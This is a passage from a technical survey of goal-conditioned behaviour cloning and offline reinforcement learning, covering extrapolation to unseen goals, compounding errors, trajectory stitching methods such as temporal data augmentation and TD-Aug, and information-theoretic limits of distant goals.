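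The bound falls below 100 R_max only if d₁ is below 0.005. The probability of any set of start–goal pairs can then change by at most a quarter of a percentage point between training and test. That allows a slight change in how often users ask for familiar goals, but not requests for goals on the other half of the table.

The bound also ignores inductive bias. It uses the policy's errors on the training data and the distance between the two distributions, so all three rules on the number line get the same value. It also assumes that one expert rule is correct for both old and new goals.

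In practice, the theorem serves as a list of things to improve. For d₁, Yang and colleagues prove that spreading the training weight evenly over all pairs minimises the worst-case shift among test distributions that are not too concentrated. This can make a rare goal count for more, but because reweighting only multiplies existing probabilities, it can't add a goal that is missing from the data.

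### Choosing which demonstrations to copy

Yang and colleagues combined these ideas in a method called GOAT. It clones relabelled data, but multiplies each example's term in the objective by

w = u(s, g) × exp(βA(s, a, g)) × k(A).

The *advantage* A estimates how much better the recorded action was than what the current policy would do. The factor k is 1 for examples whose advantage is above a threshold and 0.05 for those below it. In most tasks, the threshold rises during training until 80% of examples fall below it. The factor u is larger where five separately trained value functions differ, since they tend to differ where data are scarce.

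The test consisted of 26 simulated tasks for a robot arm or hand, 17 of them outside the training data. In one group, every recording shows the robot pushing a box around the right side of a table, and the new tasks put the box, the goal or both on the left. A trained agent supplied the data, usually with noise added and with random actions 30% of the time.

| Method | 9 familiar tasks | 17 new tasks |
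|---|---|---|
| GOAT, with a penalty on overestimated values | 91.2% | 70.9% |
| GOAT | 90.3% | 67.9% |
| Earlier weighted cloning | 88.1% | 62.1% |
| CQL with relabelled goals | 68.7% | 46.5% |
| Cloning with relabelled goals | 62.3% | 28.8% |
| Plain cloning | 59.5% | 21.7% |

When Yang and colleagues added the components one by one, weighting by advantage raised success on the new tasks by 24.3 points. The factor u, suggested by the theory of distribution shift, added 4.5 points, and they tuned its strength separately for each group of tasks. Most of the improvement therefore came from ignoring bad actions in the data. Plain cloning already failed on two in five attempts at familiar tasks, so its 21.7% success rate on the new tasks reflects poor demonstrations as well as new goals.

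Success rates also varied widely between tasks, which averages don't show. When the demonstrations showed an object being lifted only to low positions, GOAT lifted it to high ones 72% of the time, compared with 3% for plain cloning. When the task was to slide a puck to a distant target, GOAT succeeded 29% of the time and plain cloning never did.

### Cloning and offline reinforcement learning in new environments

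On those 17 tasks, plain cloning did much worse than pessimistic offline RL. Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained six methods on recordings from 200 levels of each of 16 simple video games, then tested them on 100 new levels. After training on expert play, cloning scored highest on both old and new levels. It stayed ahead on the new levels when half the data came from a player half as good. In a simulated online shop, where the agent has to buy a product that matches a written description, cloning again had the highest success rate on new descriptions.

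Poor generalisation explains only part of this result, because offline RL had trouble learning even the training levels when the data came from many of them at once. With the mixed data, performance fell by a similar amount from training levels to new ones for all the methods. When Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested on a single level with mixed data, offline RL matched or beat cloning in most games. Every offline method did worse on new levels than agents that had learned by playing, even though agents of that kind had produced the expert recordings.

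A new level changes the layout but not what the player is trying to do. The product descriptions are closer to the new goals given to the robot, but that comparison covered only cloning and two offline RL methods.

Data quality explains much of the disagreement with the robot tasks. On the half-circle problem, cloning beat CQL with ten clean trajectories but lost to it with ten noisy ones. The robot data contained many random actions, whereas even the weaker player in the video games was a trained agent. The best methods on the robot tasks also combined the two approaches, using a value function to choose which recorded actions to copy.

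Later evidence from Jung and colleagues also favours cloning. They tested a method from offline goal-conditioned RL that learns analogies between tasks. On goals outside the demonstrations, it succeeded in 6% of trials with camera images and 34% with exact states, compared with 30% and 43% for a standard cloned policy. However, its success rate with images was only 71% even on familiar goals, so part of the gap with images is not due to the goals being new.

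More varied data helped every offline method on which Mediratta and colleagues tested it. They kept the amount of data fixed at a million steps but drew it from more levels, up to 100,000, and scores on new levels rose substantially. Ten times as much data from the same 200 levels made little difference. For the cup table, this suggests using the next afternoon to record new positions, even if each gets fewer recordings.

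### How one wrong action leads to more

Cloning errors compound, because each one takes the arm further from the recorded states. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a clone chooses wrongly with probability ε in states that the expert visits, and each wrong step costs up to 1. In the worst case, the first mistake takes it somewhere it never recovers from, so a mistake at step t spoils all the steps that remain. Over T steps, the expected cost is at most

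εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ T²ε.

With an error rate of 0.1%, T²ε is 10 out of a possible 100 for a task of 100 steps, 250 out of 500 for 500 steps, and the maximum of 1,000 for 1,000 steps. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, the expected costs would be only 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

This calculation starts from a small error rate in familiar states. With a new goal, every input is unfamiliar, so the error rate may be large from the first step. Jung and colleagues asked a standard policy on a real robot to put a mug on a plate that was in a new position. The new goal often made the policy fail to pick up the mug, although the mug was where it had been in the recordings and picking it up didn't depend on where the plate was.

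Foster, Block and Misra (2024) revise the T² result in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They study an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, and a clone trained to maximise the log-probability of the recorded actions. They count mistakes per trajectory instead of per step. With n recordings, the chance that the clone disagrees with the expert anywhere along an expert trajectory is on the order of log|Π| / n. A disagreement can reduce the return by at most R, the whole return, so the expected loss is on the order of R log|Π| / n. If the reward at each step can be up to 1, R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to T, not T².

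The result requires the network to use the same parameters at every time step and the expert to be among the candidate policies. When the expert's choices vary randomly, quadratic growth can still be unavoidable. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues kept the total reward on the same scale and found that longer tasks did not increase the loss.

Robot arms need a different analysis, because their actions are continuous and a clone almost never matches the expert exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the expert and the physical system are smooth and stable, if the learned policy is simple and smooth. If the physical system is unstable, no method that learns only from fixed recordings can avoid exponential growth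 in general. For example, a one-millimetre error that grows by 10% per step becomes about 12 centimetres after 50 steps and nearly 14 metres after 100.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) presents two remedies. With action chunking, the policy executes a short sequence of actions before its next observation. Exploratory data collection adds variation to the demonstrations, so that they also show what to do in states slightly off the expert's path. The paper also explains that the 2024 result suits continuous control poorly because it requires the clone to match the expert under a distance measure for which such a match is unattainable, even when the expert is deterministic.

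Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues took another approach in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023). Their policy outputs small feedback controllers instead of raw actions, and each controller steers the robot back towards the demonstrated path. If the controllers are stable enough and the generative model is accurate, the robot's movements are guaranteed to stay close to the demonstrations. But the guarantee also assumes that test runs start from the same distribution of situations as the training runs, and it doesn't help with a goal on the unused half of the table, because no demonstrated path leads there.

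### Predicting from a difference

*Bilinear transduction*, which Netanyahu and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats some new requests as new combinations of parts that appear in the demonstrations. It picks a recorded example, the *anchor*, and represents the request as the anchor plus a difference, the *residual*. It then predicts the action from the anchor and the residual.

In a variant of the number line example, the demonstrators' first step covers a tenth of the distance to the goal, so it is 0.1 for goal 1, 0.2 for goal 2, and so on up to 1 for goal 10. If goal 1 is the anchor for predicting the first step towards −5, the residual is −6. The demonstrations include that residual, because goal 1 lies 6 below goal 7. The table shows the first step for each combination, with the resulting goal in brackets.

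| Anchor | Residual 0 | Residual +1 | Residual −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 7 | 0.7 (goal 7) | 0.8 (goal 8) | 0.1 (goal 1) |
| Goal 8 | 0.8 (goal 8) | 0.9 (goal 9) | 0.2 (goal 2) |
| Goal 1 | 0.1 (goal 1) | 0.2 (goal 2) | ? (goal −5) |

In the first two rows, the last column equals 7 times the first column minus 6 times the second: 7 × 0.7 − 6 × 0.8 = 0.1, and 7 × 0.8 − 6 × 0.9 = 0.2. If the third row follows the same pattern, the missing entry is 7 × 0.1 − 6 × 0.2 = −0.5. This is a leftward step of exactly the right size, although no demonstrator stepped left.

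A table with this kind of regularity has *low rank*, meaning that each entry is a sum of a few products, f₁(δ)g₁(a) + … + f_r(δ)g_r(a), where δ is the residual, a is the anchor and r is the rank. Here r is 2. The method trains networks to compute the f and g functions and keeps r small, so the recorded entries determine the missing ones.

Errors can grow during extrapolation. If the network learned 0.22 instead of 0.2 for goal 2 in the bottom row, the prediction for −5 would be −0.62, an error six times as large. The theory therefore requires the pattern to be *well conditioned*, meaning that the recorded entries vary enough to determine it precisely.

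In the original demonstrations every step is +1, so every known cell in the table contains +1. The simplest pattern then puts +1 in the missing cell too, and the agent walks away from −5. Its anchor and residual are as familiar as before, but the recordings no longer show how the goal affects the action.

### Bilinear Flow Policy

Earlier robotic versions of bilinear transduction worked from exact object positions, chose anchors by hand-written rules and predicted a single average action. Bilinear Flow Policy, which Jung and colleagues published in October 2026, adapts the method to camera images and to tasks with several good solutions. At each decision it works as follows:

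1. A pretrained image network with fixed weights converts the camera images into a list of features. The program adds the arm's own position readings and the coordinates of the goal.
2. The program looks for a demonstration whose goal differs from the requested one by an amount close to some difference between two training goals.
3. Within that demonstration, a learned scorer picks an anchor from a similar stage of the task. During training, the scorer learned to favour anchors that gave low errors on held-out examples.
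4. The program subtracts the anchor's features from the current ones to get the residual.
5. A *flow* model turns random noise into a short run of actions over ten small steps. The bilinear formula, usually with rank 32, gives the direction of each step.
6. The robot carries out some or all of those actions and the program starts again.

The random start allows the model to keep distinct routes instead of averaging them.

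Jung and colleagues prove that the error at new goals is at most a constant times the error on the training data:

error at new goals ≤ e^(2L+1) × κ_C × κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴) × training error.

They measure the error at new goals as the squared distance between the policy's and the expert's action distributions. L limits how sharply the learned flow can change, κ and κ_C measure how well the training data cover the parts of the new requests, and M limits the size of the flow. σ² is small when the pattern is poorly conditioned.

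In the 2023 bound, the distribution shift was an added term that training could not remove. Here it multiplies the training error, so under the theorem's assumptions, a policy that fit the recordings perfectly would also behave perfectly at new goals. But the multiplier is large. The assumptions imply that M²/σ² is at least the rank, so with rank 32 the whole multiplier is at least about 178,000. The theorem gives a reason to expect extrapolation, but it is unlikely to provide a useful numerical guarantee for a particular robot.

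It also assumes a good deal about the world:

- The expert's way of choosing actions must be the same for old and new goals.
- The features must contain everything that affects the expert's choice.
- The low-rank pattern must continue to hold for combinations of anchor and residual that nobody recorded.
- The training data must cover the anchors and residuals separately, and enough of their combinations to determine the pattern.
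- The intermediate stages of generating actions for new goals must resemble those for old ones.

A wall across the unused half of the table would break the low-rank assumption if the expert's detour around it followed no pattern in the recordings. According to Jung and colleagues, the last assumption holds if the actions needed for new goals also occur in the recordings. The step of −0.5 fails that condition. Jung and colleagues state that their design makes the coverage and conditioning assumptions plausible but does not prove that they hold.

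The table shows average success on goals outside the demonstrations. The simulations cover five manipulation tasks in seven settings.

| Method | Simulation, camera images | Simulation, exact states | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard goal-conditioned policy | 30% | 43% | 18% |
| Bilinear transduction | 58% | 86% | 39% |
| Bilinear Flow Policy | 79% | 96% | 50% |

With camera images, the new policy succeeded 2.63 times as often as the matched standard policy. Its success rate ranged from 48% in stacking cubes to 100% in the easier of two cube-pushing settings, and it still reached 97% of familiar goals. Pretrained image features helped only with the bilinear design, raising the new policy's success from 45% to 76%. The standard policy did slightly worse with them than with features it learned from scratch.

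On the real robot, the new policy's success rate was 32 percentage points higher than the standard policy's. In one task, the robot placed a mug on a plate after 127 demonstrations with the plate in a restricted area. In the other, it inserted a pipette into a rack with 32 holes after 133 demonstrations covering ten of them. The new policy clearly beat ordinary bilinear transduction with the pipette, succeeding 50% of the time compared with 34%, but its lead with the mug was small, at 51% to 45%. Jung and colleagues trained each method only once for these tests, so some of the difference could be due to luck in training.

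Failures became more common as the plate moved further from the training area. Bilinear transduction succeeded further out than the standard policy, but it too failed beyond some distance. The standard policy often failed at the initial grasp, while bilinear transduction tended to freeze. Its anchor advances with each time step even if the robot falls behind. The residual then becomes increasingly unlike those in training, and the robot stops making progress. This usually happened while the robot was grasping the mug or lining up the pipette.

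The theory also suggests two checks that engineers can make before the robot moves. One is to measure the policy's error on held-out demonstrations with familiar goals. Across 180 trained versions of the new policy, the 20% with the highest held-out error ranked about 48 percentile points worse on new goals than the 20% with the lowest. As noted earlier, this check was unreliable for the standard policy.

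The other check scores a single request by comparing its residual with 20,000 residuals from training. The score is higher when the residual lies well within them. Requests with low scores tended to have larger errors. An operator who sees a low score for a cup on the far right of the table could record a few more demonstrations first.

Jung and colleagues tested both checks by comparing the policy's predictions with an expert's actions along the expert's path. The policy's mistakes never affected the situations it was tested on next, so the results don't show how well either check predicts success once errors compound. The method also needs goals given as coordinates, and they leave images and written instructions to future work.

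## Familiar states and goals that never occurred together

A policy asked to take a cup from the kettle to the mat has to stitch two recordings together, because no single recording covers the whole route. Researchers use "stitching" for several abilities. In *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) distinguish three: finding a good route that is rare in the data, improving on the demonstrators over repeated rounds, and connecting a start to a goal when no recording connects them. They study the third, which they call *combinatorial generalisation*.

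### Five states and two demonstrators

Their example has five states and two actions, up and right. An agent that reaches state 4 or 5 stays there. Two demonstrators each make half of the recordings. One starts in state 2 and goes up twice, through state 3 to state 5. The other starts in state 1 and goes right twice, through state 3 to state 4. States 2 and 4 therefore each appear in half of the recordings, but never in the same one.

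Now pool the recordings and train a clone with no goal input. It learns β(a | s), the average behaviour in each state, so in state 3 it goes up half of the time and right half of the time. By a general result about mixtures of policies, this clone visits each state as often as the demonstrators did. It doesn't produce the same pairs of states, though:

| Start and end | Share of recordings | Share of the average clone's trips |
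|---|---|---|
| 2, then 5 | 50% | 25% |
| 2, then 4 | 0% | 25% |
| 1, then 4 | 50% | 25% |
| 1, then 5 | 0% | 25% |

Lemma 4.1 in the paper states this formally. Let p(s) be how often a policy visits state s, and p(g | s) how often it later reaches g, with later visits counting for less. Write β_h for the policy of demonstrator h. Then there are sets of demonstrators for which

E_h [ p_{β_h}(g | s) p_{β_h}(s) ] ≠ p_β(g | s) p_β(s) for some s and g.

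The left side describes the state-goal pairs that relabelling produces, and the right side describes those that the average behaviour produces. For state 2 and goal 4, the left side is zero and the right side is γ²(1 − γ)/4, or about 0.02 when the discount γ is 0.9.

Combinatorial generalisation is then the difference between a policy's success on these two sets of pairs:

E_{s, g ∼ β} [ success(s, g) ] − E_h E_{s, g ∼ β_h} [ success(s, g) ].

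A goal-conditioned clone might always solve the two recorded tasks and never solve the other two. If only end states count as goals, it would score 50% on the first term and 100% on the second, a gap of −50 points.

More recordings from the same demonstrators don't supply the missing pairs of states and goals. Each demonstrator follows one plan from start to finish, so every recording from state 2 ends in state 5. Extra data make the estimates for recorded pairs more precise, but state 2 still never appears with goal 4. The usual guarantees of supervised learning don't help either, because they cover only test examples from the same distribution as the training examples.

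A clone can still choose the correct action by accident. In state 2, the recorded action is always up, which is also the correct first step towards state 4. But whenever the goal is 4, the recorded action is to go right. Both "in state 2, go up" and "for goal 4, go right" fit the data, but only the first rule works. Ghugare and colleagues trained Decision Transformer ten times on a similar five-state grid. Three of the networks ignored the goal in the start state and succeeded. The other seven ignored the state whenever they received that goal, and failed. When the demonstrators' first action also varied with their goal, so that no network could fit the data while ignoring the goal, all ten failed. On a larger grid, the same change reduced the successes from ten out of ten to none.

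### Passing value from 4 to 3 to 2

The recordings do contain every step of the route from 2 to 4. Temporal-difference learning can use these steps separately, because each update needs only one step and the current estimate for the next state. Suppose the goal is state 4, reaching it is worth 1, and all estimates start at zero.

1. The second demonstrator's step from 3 to 4 reaches the goal, so going right in state 3 gets the value 1.
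2. The first demonstrator's step from 3 to 5 leads nowhere useful, so going up in state 3 keeps the value 0. State 3 takes the value of its best action, which is 1.
3. The first demonstrator's step from 2 to 3 leads to a state worth 1. With a discount of 0.9, going up in state 2 gets the value 0.9.

The last update takes information about how to reach state 4 from a recording that ended in state 5. Hindsight relabelling never uses the recording this way, so no term in the cloning objective contains both state 2 and goal 4. The objective also has no estimate for state 3 that would let one recording affect what the policy learns from the other.

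*Monte Carlo* methods also learn a value function, but from the outcomes of complete recordings. Every recording that passed through state 2 ended in state 5, so a table of Monte Carlo values would give state 2 a value of zero for goal 4.

### Rebuilt mazes and borrowed goals

Researchers disagreed about whether cloning methods could stitch in practice. The original Decision Transformer paper had reported that they could, but other researchers had published counterexamples. Ghugare and colleagues found that, in the standard maze datasets, most of the state-goal pairs used for testing were already in the training data. The recorded agent's direction also tended to depend on its location. In the top row of one maze, for instance, it always went right, so a policy could do well there without using the goal.

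The new data came from the same mazes, with either a rolling ball or a four-legged "ant" as the agent. Each data-collecting policy stayed in its own region, with random starts and goals, and the regions overlapped only slightly. The test tasks started in one region and ended in another. Decision Transformer and RvS, a simpler cloning method with a feed-forward network, both did poorly on these tasks. Decision Transformer hardly improved in the ball mazes with ten times as much data, 10 million steps in all, and extra layers made no difference.

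Their remedy, *temporal data augmentation*, adds the missing pairs to the training set:

1. Before training, a clustering algorithm called k-means sorts all recorded states into groups of nearby states, between 20 and 80 groups depending on the maze.
2. During training, the program draws an ordinary relabelled example, such as state 2, action up, goal 3.
3. Half of the time, it then picks a random state from the same group as the goal. This *waypoint* can come from another recording, such as the second demonstrator's visit to state 3.
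4. It replaces the goal with a random later state from the waypoint's recording, here state 4, and leaves the action alone.

The policy now trains on "in state 2, for goal 4, go up", which is correct although nobody demonstrated it.

The grouping step needs a measure of distance because real recordings only pass close to each other, whereas the two in the five-state example pass through exactly the same state. Ghugare and colleagues use straight-line distance and assume that nearby states are about equally easy to reach. That assumption fails at a thin wall, where two points on opposite sides are close in a straight line but the route between them may be long. A group that contains both points would produce examples that send the agent into the wall. Performance improved further when the clustering used only the agent's position and ignored its joint angles and velocities, but someone has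 to know which coordinates matter.

The augmentation improved both cloning methods on five of the six maze tasks. On four image-based tasks, it improved RvS on all four and Decision Transformer on three, even though the distance was just the difference between pixel values. Across all ten environments, success rose by a factor of up to 2.5. However, one round of augmentation approximates a demonstrator who switches plans once, so it supplies no examples of routes that join three or more recordings.

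### How cloning does on OGBench

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) built *OGBench*, now a common test of stitching. They argue that stitching matters even when every demonstration is perfect. If an expert moves only one object per recording, an agent has to join recordings to move two. In the benchmark's "stitch" datasets, each recording crosses at most four cells of a maze, while some test tasks require joining up to eight recordings.

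The table gives success rates in per cent on these datasets, first for goal-conditioned cloning and then for the best of five methods that learn a value function. The "teleport" maze contains holes that send the agent to a random exit.

| Agent | Medium maze | Large maze | Giant maze | Teleport maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 23 / 80 | 7 / 84 | 0 / 50 | 31 / 44 |
| Ant | 45 / 94 | 3 / 67 | 0 / 2 | 31 / 39 |
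| Humanoid | 29 / 88 | 6 / 28 | 0 / 3 | – |
| Ant, camera images | 67 / 87 | 24 / 28 | 0 / 0 | 32 / 37 |
| Humanoid, camera images | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | – |

Picking the best of five methods for each maze makes the value-based approach look better than it is, because no single method did this well everywhere. HIQL, the strongest overall, uses a value function to train one policy that picks nearby subgoals and another that reaches them. It scored 67% with the ant in the large maze, but only 13% with the point. Cloning beat all five methods at one task, in which the ant dribbles a ball across an open field, scoring 24% against 21% for the best of the five.

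These scores depend on more than stitching. With the ant in the medium maze, cloning scored 45% after training on short recordings and 29% after training on long ones that crossed the whole maze. With camera images, the scores were 67% and 11%. A policy trained on the long recordings has less stitching to do, so something else must be lowering its scores, probably that a distant training goal gives little information about the next action.

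### Imagined goals

Lawson and colleagues' method, TD-Aug, replaces the clustering with a learned model of where the agent could end up. This *geometric horizon model* generates one possible future state, at a random delay, from a state and an action. The training program then uses the generated state as an imagined goal for the recorded action. Half of the goals in each training batch are imagined, and the rest come from ordinary relabelling.

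The model can generate states that no single recording reaches because it learns from its own predictions, in the same way as a value function. If M(· | s, a) is the distribution over future states and P(· | s, a) is the distribution over the next state, then

M(· | s, a) = (1 − γ) P(· | s, a) + γ E[ M(· | s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is an action the demonstrators took there. For going up from state 2, with γ = 0.9, the next state gets a tenth of the weight and the predictions from state 3 get the rest. Demonstrators left state 3 in both directions equally often, so the model should generate state 3 10% of the time, and states 4 and 5 45% of the time each. State 4 is exactly the goal that relabelling could not supply.

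In the mazes, Lawson and colleagues simplify this by taking a′ from the same recording as s′. In the five-state example, that shortcut would remove state 4 again, because every recording that arrives from state 2 continues upwards. It does less harm in a maze, where recordings often follow the same corridor with similar actions before they separate. For robot-arm tasks, Lawson and colleagues draw the next actions from a separate learned model.

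Predictions that build on other predictions also become less accurate over long delays. TD-Aug therefore trains partly on real future states from the same recording, and takes its own predictions from a point further along that recording instead of one step ahead. This let the team set the average delay to 500 steps in the point mazes, where the success rates in per cent were:

| Method | Medium | Large | Giant | Teleport | Average |
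|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 55 | 26 | 0 | 44 | 31 |
| Cloning, with a model trained only on recorded futures | 70 | 28 | 0 | 48 | 37 |
| Cloning, with futures predicted one step at a time | 94 | 51 | 0 | 40 | 46 |
| Cloning with TD-Aug | 99 | 97 | 54 | 66 | 79 |
| Best value-based method | 88 | 89 | 54 | 2 | 58 |

The second row is a useful control because its generated goals are new but no further away than the recordings reach. Success barely rose in the large maze. The clustering method of Ghugare and colleagues averaged 50%. Lawson and colleagues recorded new point-maze data because the point often sat idle at its goal in the original recordings. These scores therefore aren't directly comparable with those in the OGBench table.

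On ant mazes with camera images, TD-Aug averaged 56% success, compared with 45% for standard cloning and 69% for HIQL. To generate goals, TD-Aug first compresses each image into a short list of numbers. Cloning from these numbers without TD-Aug scored 29%, so the rise from 29% to 56% overstates the gain over standard cloning.

In the manipulation tests, the policies trained on recordings of a simulated arm, each showing a single action such as moving one cube or pressing one button, and then had to perform several actions in a row. Cloning succeeded 13% of the time and TD-Aug 52%. Cloning trained on the original long recordings, which contain such sequences, reached only 44%. However, the policies received a simplified description of the goal, and each average covers only three training runs.

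TD-Aug still depends on temporal-difference learning, but uses it to train the goal model instead of the policy. Lawson and colleagues prove that, with exact samples and only imagined goals, TD-Aug is equivalent to copying each action in proportion to its value. This gives β(a | s) multiplied by a value, as in Bayes' rule for the perfect clone, except that the value now also counts goals reachable by switching between demonstrators. TD-Aug therefore still favours habitual actions, and gives little weight to a route from kettle to mat that demonstrators could have taken but rarely would have.

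### Representations that place a goal near its waypoints

Another approach keeps the same training goals but changes how the network encodes them. *Temporal Representation Alignment* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a cloned policy asked to go from state 2 to state 4 would succeed if the user first asked for 3 and then for 4, because both requests are in the data. If the network encodes goal 4 almost like goal 3, the policy will act as if the user had asked for 3 until it reaches state 3.

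To produce such an encoding, they add a second objective to cloning. It pulls the encoding of each state towards those of states that came later in the same recording, and pushes it away from those of other states. They tested this on a real robot arm, using tasks whose parts were in the training data but whose combinations were not. Following written instructions, it achieved the following success rates:

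| Type of task | With alignment | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Similar actions in sequence | 88.9% | 30.0% |
| Handling several objects of one type | 83.3% | 43.3% |
| Steps that depend on earlier ones, such as opening a drawer to take something out | 60.0% | 33.3% |

A comparison method that weighted actions by estimated advantage often stopped after one step, such as putting one of three food items in a bowl. The new objective made no statistically significant difference on single-step tasks, and its benefit was smaller on tasks that plain cloning could not do at all.

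Myers and colleagues prove a bound for tasks α times as long as the recordings. For α up to 2, the mean squared error of the actions rises by at most (α − 1)/(2α). When tasks are twice as long as the recordings, the bound allows an increase of 0.25, which is the largest error a policy could have if it always output 0.5, since actions lie between 0 and 1. The proof also assumes that the policy behaves as if it first inferred a waypoint, which is much of what needs to be shown.

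One drawback of pushing states apart is that two states from different recordings only ever appear as a pair to separate, even if one is easy to reach from the other. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) removes the push. Its network learns to predict the encoding of a state a random number of steps ahead, and to predict the encoding of a past state from a future one. Average success over eight OGBench datasets rose from 26% to 35%, compared with 27% for the alignment method and 32% for a version trained with temporal-difference updates. Predicting only the next state gave no overall improvement, so predicting further ahead matters.

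Almost all of that gain came from tasks with exact states, where the average rose from 21% to 33%. With camera images, it rose from 34% to 37%. Every method succeeded less often once goals were farther away than the recordings covered, and none reached the distant goals in the giant maze. The team tuned the strength of the extra objective separately for each environment.

Work from 2026 applies similar ideas outside pure cloning. *MSPR* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with encodings that predict the future at several time scales. For the ant in the medium stitching maze, the success rate was 78% with these encodings, compared with 56% with an earlier type of goal encoding and 93% with HIQL. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a generative model to propose nearby subgoals for a second policy to reach. This method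 beat single-level policies in most environments, but HIQL did better on some of the ant and humanoid mazes, which the paper attributes to the way value functions pass information between recordings. *Marginal-Preserving Coupled Diffusion Composition for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) reports that planners that generate short segments and join them also do well in the largest mazes.

### Stitching without temporal-difference updates

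In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) question whether temporal-difference learning is what allows stitching, as the five-state example suggests. An ant walking on a sheet of paper often crosses its own path, but a fly in a room almost never does, and most robot data are more like the fly's path. If no two recordings share an exact state, even temporal-difference learning can stitch them only when the network gives similar values to similar states. A Monte Carlo method with the same kind of network might then stitch too.

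Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested unseen pairings of familiar states and goals on a small grid where an agent picks up boxes and puts them down at target positions. In the first test, the agent trained on moving boxes from one quarter of the board to an adjacent quarter, then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. It could do this in two familiar stages with a shared waypoint, which the researchers call *exact stitching*. With one box, DQN, a temporal-difference method, succeeded almost every time, while two Monte Carlo methods did much worse on the test than in training. But DQN got worse with each added box and never succeeded with four.

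Many of these failures began when the agent carried one box straight to the far quarter and left the others behind. That arrangement of boxes had never occurred in training, so the agent now faced an unfamiliar state as well as an unfamiliar pairing of state and goal. Bortkiewicz and colleagues call a test *open* if efficient solutions are likely to pass through states outside the training data, and *closed* if every solution can stay within them. A low score on an open test may reflect poor stitching or poor handling of unfamiliar states, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

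Their second test is closed. During training, some boxes start on their targets and the agent moves the rest. In the test, it has to move all of them. Every arrangement of boxes is familiar, but no training task starts with all of the boxes away from their targets, so there is no shared waypoint to pass through. When agents trained to move two of three boxes had to move all three, performance dropped only a little more with Monte Carlo methods than with temporal-difference methods. The exception was a Monte Carlo version of DQN, which probably explored too little to learn the task. Much larger value networks narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both types of method, and network size mattered more than the choice of method.

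This doesn't show that a larger clone would stitch. These agents collected 500 million steps of their own experience and chose actions directly from a learned value function, with no separate policy network. Their training also paired states with goals from other recordings, usually as examples of goals that did not follow those states, whereas a clone gets no training signal for such pairs. Decision Transformer, a clone, gained nothing from extra layers in the tests by Ghugare and colleagues.

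Monte Carlo learning from fixed recordings has also had mixed results. Contrastive reinforcement learning, one of the methods that stitched on the box grid, scored between 0% and 4% on OGBench's point mazes, though it reached 53% with the ant in the medium maze. When Lawson and colleagues trained its value function with imagined goals as well, average success in the point mazes rose from 4% to 36%.

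The cup table allows both types of test. Moving one cup from the kettle to the mat is closed if the two sets of recordings cross somewhere, because the arm and the cup then pass only through recorded positions. If two cups start beside the kettle and the goal is to have both on the mat, then halfway through, one cup is on the mat and the other is still by the kettle. If the operator always worked with a single cup, no recording shows that scene, and even a policy that can join two routes perfectly may fail when it turns back for the second cup. A few recordings that start with one cup already on the mat would make that scene familiar.

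## When the goal says little about the next action

A policy can be trained on many examples of a goal and still learn to make little use of it. Relabelling a long recording produces mostly distant goals, and many different first actions can lead to the same distant goal. A network can then predict the recorded actions almost as well from the state alone. This may be why cloning did worse in one OGBench maze after training on long recordings than on short ones.

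*Conditional mutual information* measures how much the goal G tells us about the action A when we already know the state S:

I(A; G | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, G).

H(A | S) is the average uncertainty about the action given only the state, and H(A | S, G) is the average uncertainty given both the state and the goal. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

The best average log-probability a cloned policy can reach is −H(A | S, G) if it uses the goal and −H(A | S) if it doesn't. The difference, I(A; G | S), is how much using the goal can improve the training objective. When it is zero, a policy that ignores the goal can score as well as one that uses it.

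### Three cups in any order

Suppose three cups stand beside the kettle and the operator moves them all to the tray in random order. The uncertainty about which cup comes first is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

| Goal given to the policy | Cups that may have come first | Information about the first action |
|---|---|---|
| The next cup to be moved | 1 | 1.58 bits |
| The scene with two cups on the tray | 2 | 0.58 bits |
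| The scene with all three on the tray | 3 | 0 bits |

The final scene doesn't indicate which cup to choose next, because all six orders end there. Ignoring it does no harm in this state, since any cup is a good choice. But if a user asks for one particular cup, training mostly on final scenes will have done little to teach the network what that request means.

### Why distant goals carry less information

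The table follows a general rule, which Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, prove for demonstrators whose behaviour depends only on the current state. For a delay k and any longer delay k′,

I(A_t; S_{t+k} | S_t) − I(A_t; S_{t+k′} | S_t) = I(A_t; S_{t+k} | S_t, S_{t+k′}) ≥ 0.

The action can affect the later state only through the earlier one, so the later state can't contain any information about the action that the earlier one lacks. Information is lost when different routes lead to the same state. This can happen when an operator makes a mistake and corrects it, or when the same job can be done in several good orders, as with the cups.

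A distant goal can be more informative about the next action than a nearer one if each demonstrator follows a private plan. Suppose one operator always passes left of the kettle and ends at the tray, another always passes right and ends at the mat, and their paths cross on the way. Knowing that an operator will reach the crossing point doesn't help predict the first turn, because both operators reach it, but knowing the destination is enough to predict the turn with certainty.

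Mutual information is symmetric, so if goals carry little information about actions, actions also carry little information about goals. Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026), in *Three Steps at a Time*, measured something close to this on noisy recordings of a robot arm moving a cube. Their network had to pick the true later state from a batch of candidates. Giving it one action as well as the current state raised its accuracy by only about 4.5 percentage points, and giving it 30 consecutive actions raised it by about 9.5.

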